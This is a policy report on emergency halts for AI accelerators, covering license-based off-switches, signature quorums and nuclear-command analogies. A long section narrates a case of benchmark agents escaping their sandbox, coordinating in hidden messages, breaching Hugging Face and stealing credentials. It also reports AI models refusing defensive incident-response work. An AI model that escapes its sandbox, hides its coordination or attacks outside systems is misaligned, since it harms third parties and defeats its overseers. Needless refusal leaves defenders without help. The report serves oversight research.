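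Licenses could also vary in length from chip to chip. The authority could issue 12-hour licenses to the largest clusters, where staff are always present to fix a failed renewal, and weekly or monthly ones to hospitals and universities. It could issue shorter ones during a period of concern, but each chip would switch only when its existing license ran out.

Whatever the value of *T*, an embedded off-switch's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If the authority has stopped signing licenses, cutting power to the chips halts them immediately, and they stay halted when the power returns. An operator who has lost control of the software but can still reach the power supply could use this to stop the chips. The reset would also complicate recovery from a blackout, because a data center would need a new license for every block before resuming work.

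### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Governments hope never to use their nuclear weapons, so keeping them locked costs almost nothing from day to day. An AI accelerator earns money only while it runs, so a lock that defaults to "off" loses the owner money whenever it stops the chip by mistake. This difference is the weakest point in the case for using permissive action links (PALs) as a model for chip licenses. Defaulting to "off" is clearly right for a bomb, but it is right for a chip only if the danger from AI is serious enough to justify the interruptions.

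The world also has millions of AI accelerators, compared with about 12,000 nuclear warheads. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block's license were renewed twice a day, an authority would have to sign 20 billion licenses a day, or about 230,000 a second. If one renewal in a billion failed, 20 blocks a day would stop by accident.

No person could approve licenses at that rate. A PAL code can stay in a safe until the president releases it, but the keys for chip licenses would have to be in automatic equipment that runs constantly. People would intervene only to stop it. An attacker would therefore have many more chances to misuse the keys than a thief has to steal a PAL code. A practical system would probably use fewer blocks, or one license for many blocks, but sharing a license would give up some of the independence that makes Petrie's design hard to defeat.

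Custody is probably the most important difference between warheads and AI chips. Governments own their warheads and guard them, so a PAL has to resist a thief only until soldiers recover the weapon. Private companies own most accelerators and can examine them for years without anyone noticing. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to withstand a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, and hopes it would also withstand a government.

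*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments will find AI chips much harder to consolidate if manufacturers keep selling them to many small buyers. It recommends limiting those sales and encouraging people to rent computing power from large data centers, which are easier to track. This would bring custody of AI chips a little closer to that of nuclear weapons, but it would also give a few cloud companies even more control over who can use AI.

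AI chips are also spread across many countries. NATO allies accepted American locks on the bombs at their bases, but the bombs belonged to the United States. A country that has paid for its own chips has much less reason to let a foreign official turn them off. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and notes that proposals to share the authority among several countries remain undeveloped.

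A lock meant for data centers should not go on every graphics processor. Nvidia points out that its products are also in CT scanners and air-traffic systems, where a chip disabled by an expired license could kill someone. Manufacturers can easily separate data-center chips from the others at the factory. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023.

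### What exists in late 2026

None of the work so far has produced a lock in a commercial data-center accelerator.

| Design | What it does | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie, firmware license | Stops the chip when its licensed clock cycles run out | Design on paper |
| Petrie, embedded off-switch | Stops the chip when its blocks' allowances run out | Design on paper |
| Forzani | Stops or slows the chip when a trigger arrives | Circuit code verified on two GPU designs |
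| Malek | Slows the chip by removing fast memory | Simulation and circuit code |
| Ma and Forzani | Slows the chip by restricting several kinds of memory | Simulation of an Nvidia A100 |
| El-Hadedy | Starts only jobs that an authority has approved | Working prototype on a small FPGA |

In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated hardware mechanisms for restricting AI chips as low in readiness because they lacked even functional prototypes. In April 2026, Ansari similarly rated embedded off-switches as still needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas with no working prototype. The Princeton circuits and El-Hadedy's gate have since brought working prototypes closer, but only on small devices. Work on Petrie's design also seems to be continuing, since Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos for a security block.

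The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their processors. It shows that a large chipmaker can run a licensing system. But Intel's customers have agreed to pay for extra features, and nobody relies on the lock to stop a hostile government or an AI.

New hardware would take years to replace the chips now in use. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. The older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work. If that work started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four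 years for development and four more years for deployment.

Even these figures are optimistic for an emergency halt. They measure when old chips stop being useful for building the most advanced models, but an escaped AI needs only enough computing power to run, and it could get that from chips that leading companies had abandoned years before. Old chips can also help with training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could combine new, tracked chips with older, unregistered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator noticing.

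Using firmware, the built-in code that controls a chip, would be faster. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a team could produce a trial version of the firmware license in three months and a sturdier one in six, and that it might be possible to deploy it within a year. An update could then add it to chips that customers already own. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, including a check that its firmware comes from the manufacturer and a block on reinstalling older versions.

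Petrie and Aarne caution that someone with physical access could defeat the firmware check with a precisely timed voltage pulse. This is a serious flaw for smuggled chips. It matters less when an AI has gone out of control in a cooperative company's data center, because the AI can't attach a probe to a circuit board. But the AI might find a bug in the firmware, which would leave every chip running that version exposed until its owner installed a corrected one. A firmware license could still be useful in the years before a hardware one is ready.

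The main obstacle to a firmware license is commercial, because only the manufacturer can sign new firmware and Nvidia opposes any kill switch. Owners would also have to install the update, which a government could require at home but not easily abroad. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. Until a manufacturer agrees or a law compels one, an emergency halt will depend on reaching the people who run the data centers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates controls at the data-center level as ready to use now.

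## How many people must agree

The designer of a halt has to decide how many people must approve it, whether it works through an off signal or an expired license. The two-person rule in nuclear command governs the people who handle the weapons and carry out a launch order. The president alone decides whether to launch, so the rule doesn't set a minimum of two for approving a halt. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) report in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that experts at a workshop on nuclear command saw an urgent need to reconsider the president's sole authority.

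### Two people to carry out an order

Blair explains that the two-person rule applies whenever anyone comes near nuclear weapons or the equipment that controls them. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes a Minuteman launch control center, the underground room where two officers kept watch, as a "no-lone zone" that nobody could enter alone. Each officer put a padlock on the metal box that held the launch keys, so neither could open it without the other. If an order came, both had to agree that it was authentic before inserting their keys. The two key switches were 12 feet apart, according to the Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, too far for one person to reach both.

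These steps protect against a disturbed or disloyal officer and against a misreading of the message, but only if people follow the rule. Blair writes that crew members slept on duty for years while the Air Force knowingly ignored it, which left one officer awake at the controls. One officer might also bully the other. To prevent this, a committee that reviewed the Minuteman design before the missile entered service proposed a simple wall between the two officers during a launch (U.S. Air Force, *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group*, 1961).

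On a missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key needed for a launch. Knight-Boyle reports that four people must take part: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If so, any of the four could apparently prevent a launch by refusing. A missile squadron on land spreads its votes among several crews, so one refusal matters much less.

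### Votes and inhibits in a missile squadron

Launching a Minuteman squadron's missiles takes votes from two of its five launch centers, and both officers in a center must agree to cast its vote. Three whole crews can therefore refuse without stopping a launch, but four officers in four different centers could leave only one vote. Even that might not stop a launch. According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, the Air Force can set the missiles to accept a launch command from an aircraft if something has happened to all the crews on the ground.

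A center can also try to stop a launch that another center has started. The 1961 report describes how this worked in the original design, though the equipment has changed since. If one center sent a launch command by mistake, another could send an inhibit command, which put the missiles on hold. A disloyal officer could have used the same command to block a genuine launch, so a second launch command overrode the hold. If an attack destroyed four of the centers, the last one could launch the missiles alone after six hours. Wiese confirms that several centers can still override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch.

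The committee found a dangerous flaw in this arrangement. After a launch command and an inhibit, the missiles stayed "cocked" until someone took action at each silo. In the meantime, a single launch command from another center would fire them. The committee warned that the officers would be "quite trigger happy" at that moment, and one disturbed person could then cause a launch that normally required two centers. It recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay. Under one proposal, a launch command would expire after about five minutes, so the second vote would have to arrive within that time.

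For the same reason, signatures for a hardware halt should expire. Otherwise, if a halt needs two signatures, one left over from a false alarm on Monday could combine with a mistaken one on Friday to trigger a halt. Each signature should also name the incident and the chips it covers.

An inhibit command is less suitable for an AI halt than for a missile launch. Delaying a launch gives officers time to find out whether the order was a mistake, and nothing irreversible happens while the missiles stay in their silos. A signer who could delay a halt might give an AI time to escape.

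The Air Force uses a stricter rule for changing a missile's target. Adkins's *ICBM Command and Control* describes an upgrade, begun in 1973, in which a second launch center checks the new target data as the first sends it. Any mismatch cancels the change, which is harmless because the missile keeps its old target. A halt authority could use a similar rule for administrative changes, such as replacing a signer's key, because the existing keys would keep working until everyone agreed.

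### The chance of a wrongful or failed halt

Suppose that *n* people each hold a key, and that chips accept an off signal only if *k* of them have signed it. A higher *k* makes a wrongful halt less likely but a failed halt more likely. Two probabilities determine by how much:

- *p* is the chance that a signer wrongly signs in a false alarm.
- *q* is the chance that a signer signs when a halt is needed.

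If the signers decide independently, the number of signatures follows the binomial distribution. A wrongful halt happens when at least *k* people sign in a false alarm:

*W*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

A failed halt happens when fewer than *k* people sign in a real emergency:

*F*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 0 to *k* − 1

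C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With five signers, for example, there are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three sign in a false alarm is 10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

This example has five signers, with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.9. These values, and all the costs and frequencies below, are illustrative. A signer might fail to sign in a real emergency because of doubt, illness or a dead phone, so *q* measures availability as well as judgment.

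A halt authority could estimate *q* by running drills. The military tests its launch procedures in a similar way, including simulated Minuteman launches twice a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The results are classified, and the institute warns that the military's methods may overstate the system's reliability in a war. Halt drills could also overstate reliability if signers knew when to expect them.

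The best quorum also depends on how often each situation arises and how much each error costs. If false alarms happen *f* times a year and real emergencies *r* times a year, the expected yearly loss is:

*L*(*k*) = *f* × *W*(*k*) × (cost of a wrongful halt) + *r* × *F*(*k*) × (cost of a failed halt)

Suppose there is one false alarm a year and one real emergency every 100 years, and that a failed halt causes 1,000 units of harm. The table compares a wrongful order that causes 1 unit of harm with one that causes 1,000,000.

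| Signatures needed (of 5) | Chance of a wrongful halt in a false alarm | Chance of a failed halt in an emergency | Yearly loss if a wrongful order costs 1 | Yearly loss if a wrongful order costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 0.049 | 49,010 |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.046% | **0.0056** | 980 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.86% | 0.086 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.000005% | 8.1% | 0.81 | **0.86** |
| 5 | 0.00000001% | 41% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

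If a wrongful halt does little harm, requiring two signatures is best. One signature would allow too many wrongful halts, while requiring a third would cause more harm through failed halts than it would prevent by blocking wrongful ones. Requiring all five people to sign is a poor rule whether a wrongful halt does little harm or a lot, because the halt would fail in about two emergencies out of five.

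The case where the harm from a wrongful order is set at 1,000,000 is closer to a nuclear launch, since acting by mistake is a thousand times worse than failing to act. Four signatures are then best. With the same people and formula, a launch therefore needs a much stricter rule than a brief halt.

The best quorum isn't very sensitive to the exact costs. Going from *k* signatures to *k* + 1 makes a difference only when exactly *k* people sign. The extra signature is therefore worth requiring if

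*f* × (cost of a wrongful halt) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> > *r* × (cost of a failed halt) × *q*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

With the values above, two signatures are best if a wrongful halt costs between about 0.09 and 83 units. Three are best from there to about 74,000 units, and four up to about 66 million. Each further signature is worthwhile only when a wrongful halt costs 891 times more. A designer can therefore choose a reasonable quorum from rough estimates, provided the signers are independent.

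The quorum can also rise with the size of the halt. For instance, any two signers might be allowed to stop one data center for a few hours, while a national shutdown would need three or four.

### When signers make the same mistake

The 1961 committee warned against assuming that people who work in similar environments act independently. It had no systematic data, but observed that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers "occur in spurts". The committee also thought that two people might not be enough for Minuteman, because a single error could launch 50 missiles. It admitted that nobody knew how likely groups were to collude.

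The most likely shared error in a halt is a false warning that all the signers see. Suppose that 99 out of 100 false alarms are easy to recognize, but the other is so convincing that each signer has a 50 percent chance of signing. A signer who wrongly signs in about 0.5 percent of the easy cases still has an average *p* of 0.01. With a quorum of three, however, the chance of a wrongful halt is 0.5 percent, about 500 times the 0.001 percent expected if errors were independent, because the convincing alarm causes nearly all the wrongful halts.

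Shared errors also change the best quorum. If a wrongful order causes a loss of 1,000,000, the best quorum rises from four signatures to all five, and the expected loss rises from 0.86 a year to about 317. For the short halt, two signatures are still best, and the expected loss rises only from 0.0056 to about 0.013. Shared errors are therefore a much stronger argument against relying on a quorum for a launch than for a short halt.

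Signers who share an employer can also fail together. For example, all five might work for the company whose chips they would stop, and its managers might tell them not to sign in one emergency out of ten. If the signers always obey and otherwise always sign, *q* is still 0.9, but the chance of a failed halt is now 10 percent whether the rule requires one signature or five, because either all five sign or none do.

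A shared network can make all the signers unreachable at once. In October 2010, a Minuteman squadron's five launch centers in Wyoming lost communication with its 50 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the failure to a suspected mechanical fault in one part. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that it lasted nearly 45 minutes. Having five centers did not help because they all depended on the same communications system.

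If all five keys were on computers connected to one company network, a person or an AI that took over the network might be able to produce every signature. The 1961 committee found a similar weakness in Minuteman. One person doing maintenance at a silo could get into the equipment that checked the launch codes, learn the codes and, given enough time, generate two launch commands, which would have counted as two votes. The committee recommended sending several guards with the maintenance staff and making the equipment destroy its codes when anyone opened it.

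Separating the signers can reduce these risks. Minuteman's designers did this by requiring votes from two centers, so two officers in one room who fall under the same influence still need officers in another room to agree. A simpler rule would work better if officers acted independently. With ten independent officers and the *p* and *q* values used above, the Minuteman rule would cause a wrongful launch in about one false alarm in 10 million and fail to launch in 0.55 percent of real cases. Requiring any five of the ten to agree would reduce these figures to about one in 40 million and 0.015 percent.

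Even separate rooms don't guarantee that officers act independently. The National Park Service tells of a missile officer who wanted to listen to a football game on the radio system that headquarters used for surprise checks. An officer at another center agreed to impersonate him for the check. The deception was harmless, but it meant that the check didn't test the two centers separately.

For a hardware halt, at least one signer should come from outside the company and have separate evidence, such as data from the power supply or the network provider. Each signer should keep the key on a device that the company's systems cannot reach. This independence costs money. The 1961 committee considered giving a guard beside each missile a switch that could block a launch, but the Air Force estimated that this would double the missile's operating cost over five years. The committee settled for extra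 switches in the existing launch centers, which were cheaper but less independent.

### Counting refusals under licenses

The arithmetic reverses if chips need a license to keep running. If *k* of *n* signers must approve each renewal, the chips stop when fewer than *k* approve, so a halt requires *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

| Signatures needed to renew (of 5) | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|
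| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

A designer who wants any two of five signers to be able to stop the chips must require four signatures for renewal. Copying the two-signature rule from the off signal would be a serious mistake, because the chips would then stop only if four signers refused to renew. If each signer independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency, the chance of a failed halt is 8.1 percent with the two-signature rule, compared with 0.046 percent when renewal takes four signatures.

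Under licenses, silence also counts as a refusal, which is very different from nuclear practice. Minuteman crews must send their missiles a "stand-down" message every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. If no one responds within ten minutes, the missiles begin to check for a command from an aircraft, but they don't launch without one.

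Counting silence as a refusal makes a failed halt less likely, since a signer who is asleep or cut off no longer prevents a halt. But it makes accidental halts more likely, and renewals happen far more often than false alarms. Each signer would need a server to approve renewals automatically. Suppose the chips renew their licenses twice a day, each of five servers is unavailable 1 percent of the time, and nobody can retry a missed renewal. Requiring all five signatures would stop the chips about 36 times a year. Requiring four would stop them about seven times in ten years, and requiring three, about once in 140 years.

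Early renewal would greatly improve these figures but make a halt slower. The servers would need separate suppliers and networks, because otherwise one faulty software update could take them all down on the same day.

Stolen or lost keys also have different effects in the two systems. A thief needs *k* keys to forge either an off signal or a license, so a large quorum protects chip users from wrongful halts in the first system and makes halts harder to evade in the second. But with licenses, permanently losing *n* − *k* + 1 keys would stop every chip for good, unless the signers had backups. If four of five signatures were required, losing two keys would be enough.

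A halt authority that used both methods could require two signatures for an off signal and four for a license renewal. Any two signers could then immediately stop the chips they could reach, and stop the rest by refusing to renew their licenses. To require three people for a halt instead, the authority would have to raise the off-signal requirement to three signatures and lower the renewal requirement to three.

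### Signers in several countries

A quorum could also let several governments share control. Petrie recommends one mainly so that someone who stole keys from one organization could not issue unlimited licenses. The paper suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible authorizers, but treats how they would decide as outside its scope.

Cryptographers have two main ways to build such a quorum. In a multisignature scheme, each government has a separate key and the chip counts the valid signatures. This shows who signed, but the chip has to store several public keys and check several signatures, which takes more time or more circuitry. In a threshold scheme, each government holds a share of one private key, and any *k* of them can together produce a single signature. The chip then checks just that one signature, however many governments hold shares.

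The difference matters if membership changes. Petrie's design builds the public keys permanently into the chip, so governments using a multisignature scheme could not replace one that left the agreement. A threshold scheme would allow new shares of the same private key, but the old shares would still work together, so enough governments would have to destroy theirs to prevent a group of former members from signing.

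Choosing *k* is a political problem as well as a technical one. If five countries had to approve renewals unanimously, any one of them could stop everyone's chips, including those of a rival in a trade dispute. If three signatures were enough, a country worried about a dangerous AI would have to persuade two others to refuse too. Governments that depend heavily on AI would probably want a low renewal quorum, while those that most fear a rival's AI would want a high one. Allies who share intelligence might make the same mistake or refuse as a group, so the five governments' decisions might not be independent.

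Petrie suggested different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key, but the idea could also make a compromise easier. Each country's chips could have their own group of signers, with the home government holding one or two of the keys. Foreign signers could still stop the chips, but more of them would have to agree.

Proposals for international control are much less detailed than this. Ansari lists several, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits on computing, offline licenses and a register of chips. All were still concepts or at an early stage of negotiation in April 2026. Before building a shared signing system, governments would also have to agree on what counts as an emergency, whether an absent member counts as refusing, and how long each member has to respond.

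## How fast the order must come and who acts if leaders cannot

Collecting signatures takes time, and a president may have less than ten minutes to answer a missile attack. An AI emergency is less predictable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company began shutting down the tests more than 11 days after its agents had escaped onto the internet, and slow approval explains very little of that delay.

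### The minutes in a launch under attack

Launching under attack means firing missiles after the enemy has launched but before its warheads land. The pressure to do this comes from the fear of losing the missiles or the person who can order their use. An enemy knows where the land-based missiles are and could destroy most of them in their silos. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, adds that if the president died before acting, getting a valid order from a successor would be very difficult. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once led NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

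The table gives a rough time budget for responding to an attack from Russia. The 30-minute flight and the crews' two minutes match the estimates given earlier, but the other figures are illustrative.

| Minutes after the enemy's launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1 to 6 | Warning teams assess the data and officers set up the emergency conference |
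| 6 to 12 | Officers reach and brief the president, while the first radar data arrive |
| 12 to 20 | The president consults advisers and decides |
| 20 to 23 | The command center checks the president's code, then writes and sends the order |
| 23 to 25 | Crews check the order and launch |
| 25 to 30 | The missiles get clear before the warheads land |

A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach Washington in about 15 minutes. In this time budget, the steps before and after the president's decision take 17 minutes, not counting the margin at the end. Officers would have to shorten those steps to give the president any time to think.

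### Three false alarms

Early on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and after about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false.

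On June 3, 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing for no apparent reason, the displays at different headquarters didn't match, and the sensors showed nothing, so the officers concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. The same fault recurred three days later. Engineers traced it to a computer chip worth less than a dollar, which had corrupted messages that should have shown zero missiles.

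On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning center when the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not much trust the new system. Ground radars detected nothing, but he later recalled that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

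The American officers could resolve their doubts quickly by comparing the screens with the original sensor data. Petrov had to wait 23 minutes, almost three times as long as the president's eight minutes in the table.

### Ordering early and firing late

Winnefeld thinks time pressure could lead a president to doubt a real attack and fail to respond, or to believe a false warning and launch missiles that nobody can recall. His proposal, "decide under attack", would let the president order a response at once but have the forces wait a few hours before carrying it out. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, the response would still come from submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles.

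A few hours would have been more than enough to resolve the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. The plan would also give an enemy who knew about it less reason to kill the president. A president who survived could change the response after learning more about the attack, and one who was certain from the start could still order an immediate launch.

The main objection is that the forces would launch if they heard nothing further. If a president ordered a delayed response to a false alarm and then lost contact with the forces, they would attack a country that had done nothing. Winnefeld accepts this risk because he considers it extremely unlikely that a false warning, a launch order and the loss of the president or the command network would all happen together. But he acknowledges that a cyberattack could produce a false warning, and the same attacker might also be able to block the cancellation.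 A president might also be more willing to order a launch if the order seemed easy to cancel.

Winnefeld acknowledges that bombers can already turn back, but notes that they are only a small part of the force and are rarely on alert. His plan might also seem to make land-based missiles unnecessary, since most of them would not survive to take part, but he would keep them for an immediate response and in case the other weapons had a technical failure.

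A hardware halt should reverse this sequence, because stopped chips can be restarted. The halt authority should stop the suspect chips first, then use the next few hours to decide whether to keep them stopped. A built-in delay would leave the AI running, and if it could read the company's messages, it would learn about the halt in advance. Some delay still makes sense where a sudden stop could endanger people, for instance to let a hospital switch to a backup.

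### How OpenAI stopped its agents

The OpenAI models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and exploit software flaws. As agents, they ran programs and used tools on their own inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. They could get software packages only through an internal service called Artifactory.

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents left messages for one another in Artifactory, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They then used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

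| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After Artifactory fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it, and take it offline |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
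| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives the agents its internal settings, including credentials |
| July 11, 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action in the Hugging Face attack |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
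| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks new tests |

Most of these times come from OpenAI's report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI calculates that the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server process to high-level control across several groups of machines.

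Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and an AI that sorts security alerts detected them by connecting several signals. Most of the agents' attempts failed, which made the successful ones harder to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying the path that worked was "hidden inside the noise".

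Some of Hugging Face's delay came after detection. Its system connected the signals correctly but failed to escalate the alert, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*. This fits one of Hugging Face's later changes, which was to have severe alerts page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The company then switched to an open model that it could run itself. A halt authority that plans to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand that the AI will not refuse the work.

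### Where the time went

About 281.5 hours passed between the agents' arrival on the internet on July 8 and the first steps to stop the tests on July 19. The alert on July 19 came 276 hours in. Staff noticed the alert, investigated it and got approval in the remaining five and a half hours, so approval took at most 2 percent of the total. OpenAI does not say how long each step took.

A simple inequality shows when faster approval would help. Measure every time from the start of the emergency, and let

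- *D* be the time until someone recognizes the danger
- *A* be the time needed to authorize a halt
- *S* be the time the chips take to stop
- *E* be the moment when the AI does the harm that the halt is meant to prevent

A halt works only if *D* + *A* + *S* < *E*. Cutting *A* to zero helps only if *E* falls between *D* + *S* and *D* + *A* + *S*. If *S* is small, that period ran from hour 276 to hour 281.5 in the OpenAI case. The agents got their first credentials from a Hugging Face server at about hour 77, and their attack was over by hour 134. Even an instant signature on July 19 would have come almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

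It could have limited the damage at OpenAI itself. Less than three hours after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm. About 75 minutes later, the agents took over one of the machines running Artifactory. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing would probably have prevented both if someone had seen the alert immediately.

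Calling the first 276 hours "detection" is generous to OpenAI, though, because its staff had already seen several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. On June 27, the on-call staff knew that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network, but let the test continue. On July 5, responders found that Artifactory was compromised, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

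Faster signing would not have helped with any of these warnings, because the people who saw them did not think a stop was necessary. They needed a lower threshold for stopping. Petrov was right to doubt his alarm, because treating it as real could have led to an irreversible attack. The staff on call on June 27 could have paused a test and restarted it the next day, so they had much less reason to wait for proof.

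OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read models' written reasoning as they work. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate with hindsight, so it may be optimistic. But even half a day would have been enough to reach several signers, so the size of the quorum would hardly have mattered.

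A government halt authority would have faced another delay. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose model it was or where it was running. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on July 20, a week after the attack ended, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Until then, an official with a signed "off" signal would not have known which chips to send it to. The official might also have heard about the problem late, because the AI Kill Switch Act would allow companies up to 15 days to report an incident.

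Stopping the models also took longer than giving the order. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the attack, but on July 29 it found another version still in use. Some of the activity on July 19 came from a different unreleased model, which had found a signing key left behind by the earlier agents. A hardware halt would have an advantage because it stops whatever is running on the chips, but someone would still have to know which chips to stop.

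Fast approval matters most when a newly detected AI could do its most serious damage within minutes, for instance by copying its own weights over an open connection. Someone on duty needs to be able to stop it without finding a senior official first.

### Permission given in advance

Nuclear planners faced a harsher version of the same problem, because an attack might kill the senior officials. They responded with pre-delegation, which gave commanders authority in advance. In May 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Feaver and Geers note that he wrote parts of the instructions himself. He urged the "utmost discretion" in using them and wanted the commanders briefed so that they would all understand them the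 same way.

From Eisenhower's presidency to Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, as many as seven senior commanders had this authority at one time. Not all of them interpreted it cautiously. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet planes before they took off if he saw them massing for an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

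By 1968, the instructions provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Commanders might apparently have destroyed China because of something the Soviet Union did. In October of that year, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries and making the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these permissions in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain.

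Feaver and Geers consider pre-delegation better than the alternatives. The presidential line of succession is slow, and few of the people in it would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Passing command down through the military could create several "presidents" at once as communications failed and recovered. Pre-delegation is simple and almost free, whereas a network that could survive any attack would be extremely expensive. Pre-delegation also has a clearer legal basis, because the commander is following the president's own instructions. The president can make those instructions as narrow as desired and take back control when communications return.

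The strongest reason against delegating launch authority in advance is that a lock on the weapon cannot stop the delegated commander. The commander must already have the unlock code in case nobody can send it, so the country depends on the commander's integrity.

The instructions are also hard to write. They must be specific enough to limit the commander but flexible enough for events that nobody foresaw. Publishing them helps deter an enemy, but publishing too much helps the enemy defeat the system. Returning control to civilians is straightforward in theory but could be very difficult during a war.

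Feaver and Geers find pre-delegation easier to justify for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear air-defense missiles of the Cold War. These were useful only for a few minutes and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. A halt of the country's own chips is defensive in the same sense and does much less damage.

A halt authority could give duty officers keys that worked without further approval. Chips, like bombs, could not check whether an officer had a good reason, but they could limit what the officer's signature did, which would make the officer's integrity matter much less. For example, the chips might accept the signature for stopping one data center for six hours but reject it for anything larger, or for a second stop immediately afterwards.

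Chips that need a current license to run would stop if no one renewed it, so pre-delegation would be needed to keep them running rather than to halt them. Perhaps a backup office could issue renewals. That office could also keep a dangerous AI running, so the licenses it issues should expire soon.

### Extending the idea to cyber defense

In 2017, Feaver and Geers asked whether military cyber defenders should have pre-delegated authority too. They saw three similarities with nuclear war: attacks can be very fast, attacks often come as a surprise, and political leaders may not understand the technology well. Some cyberattacks could be too fast even for a delegated officer, so Feaver and Geers suggested automated responses, at least for defense.

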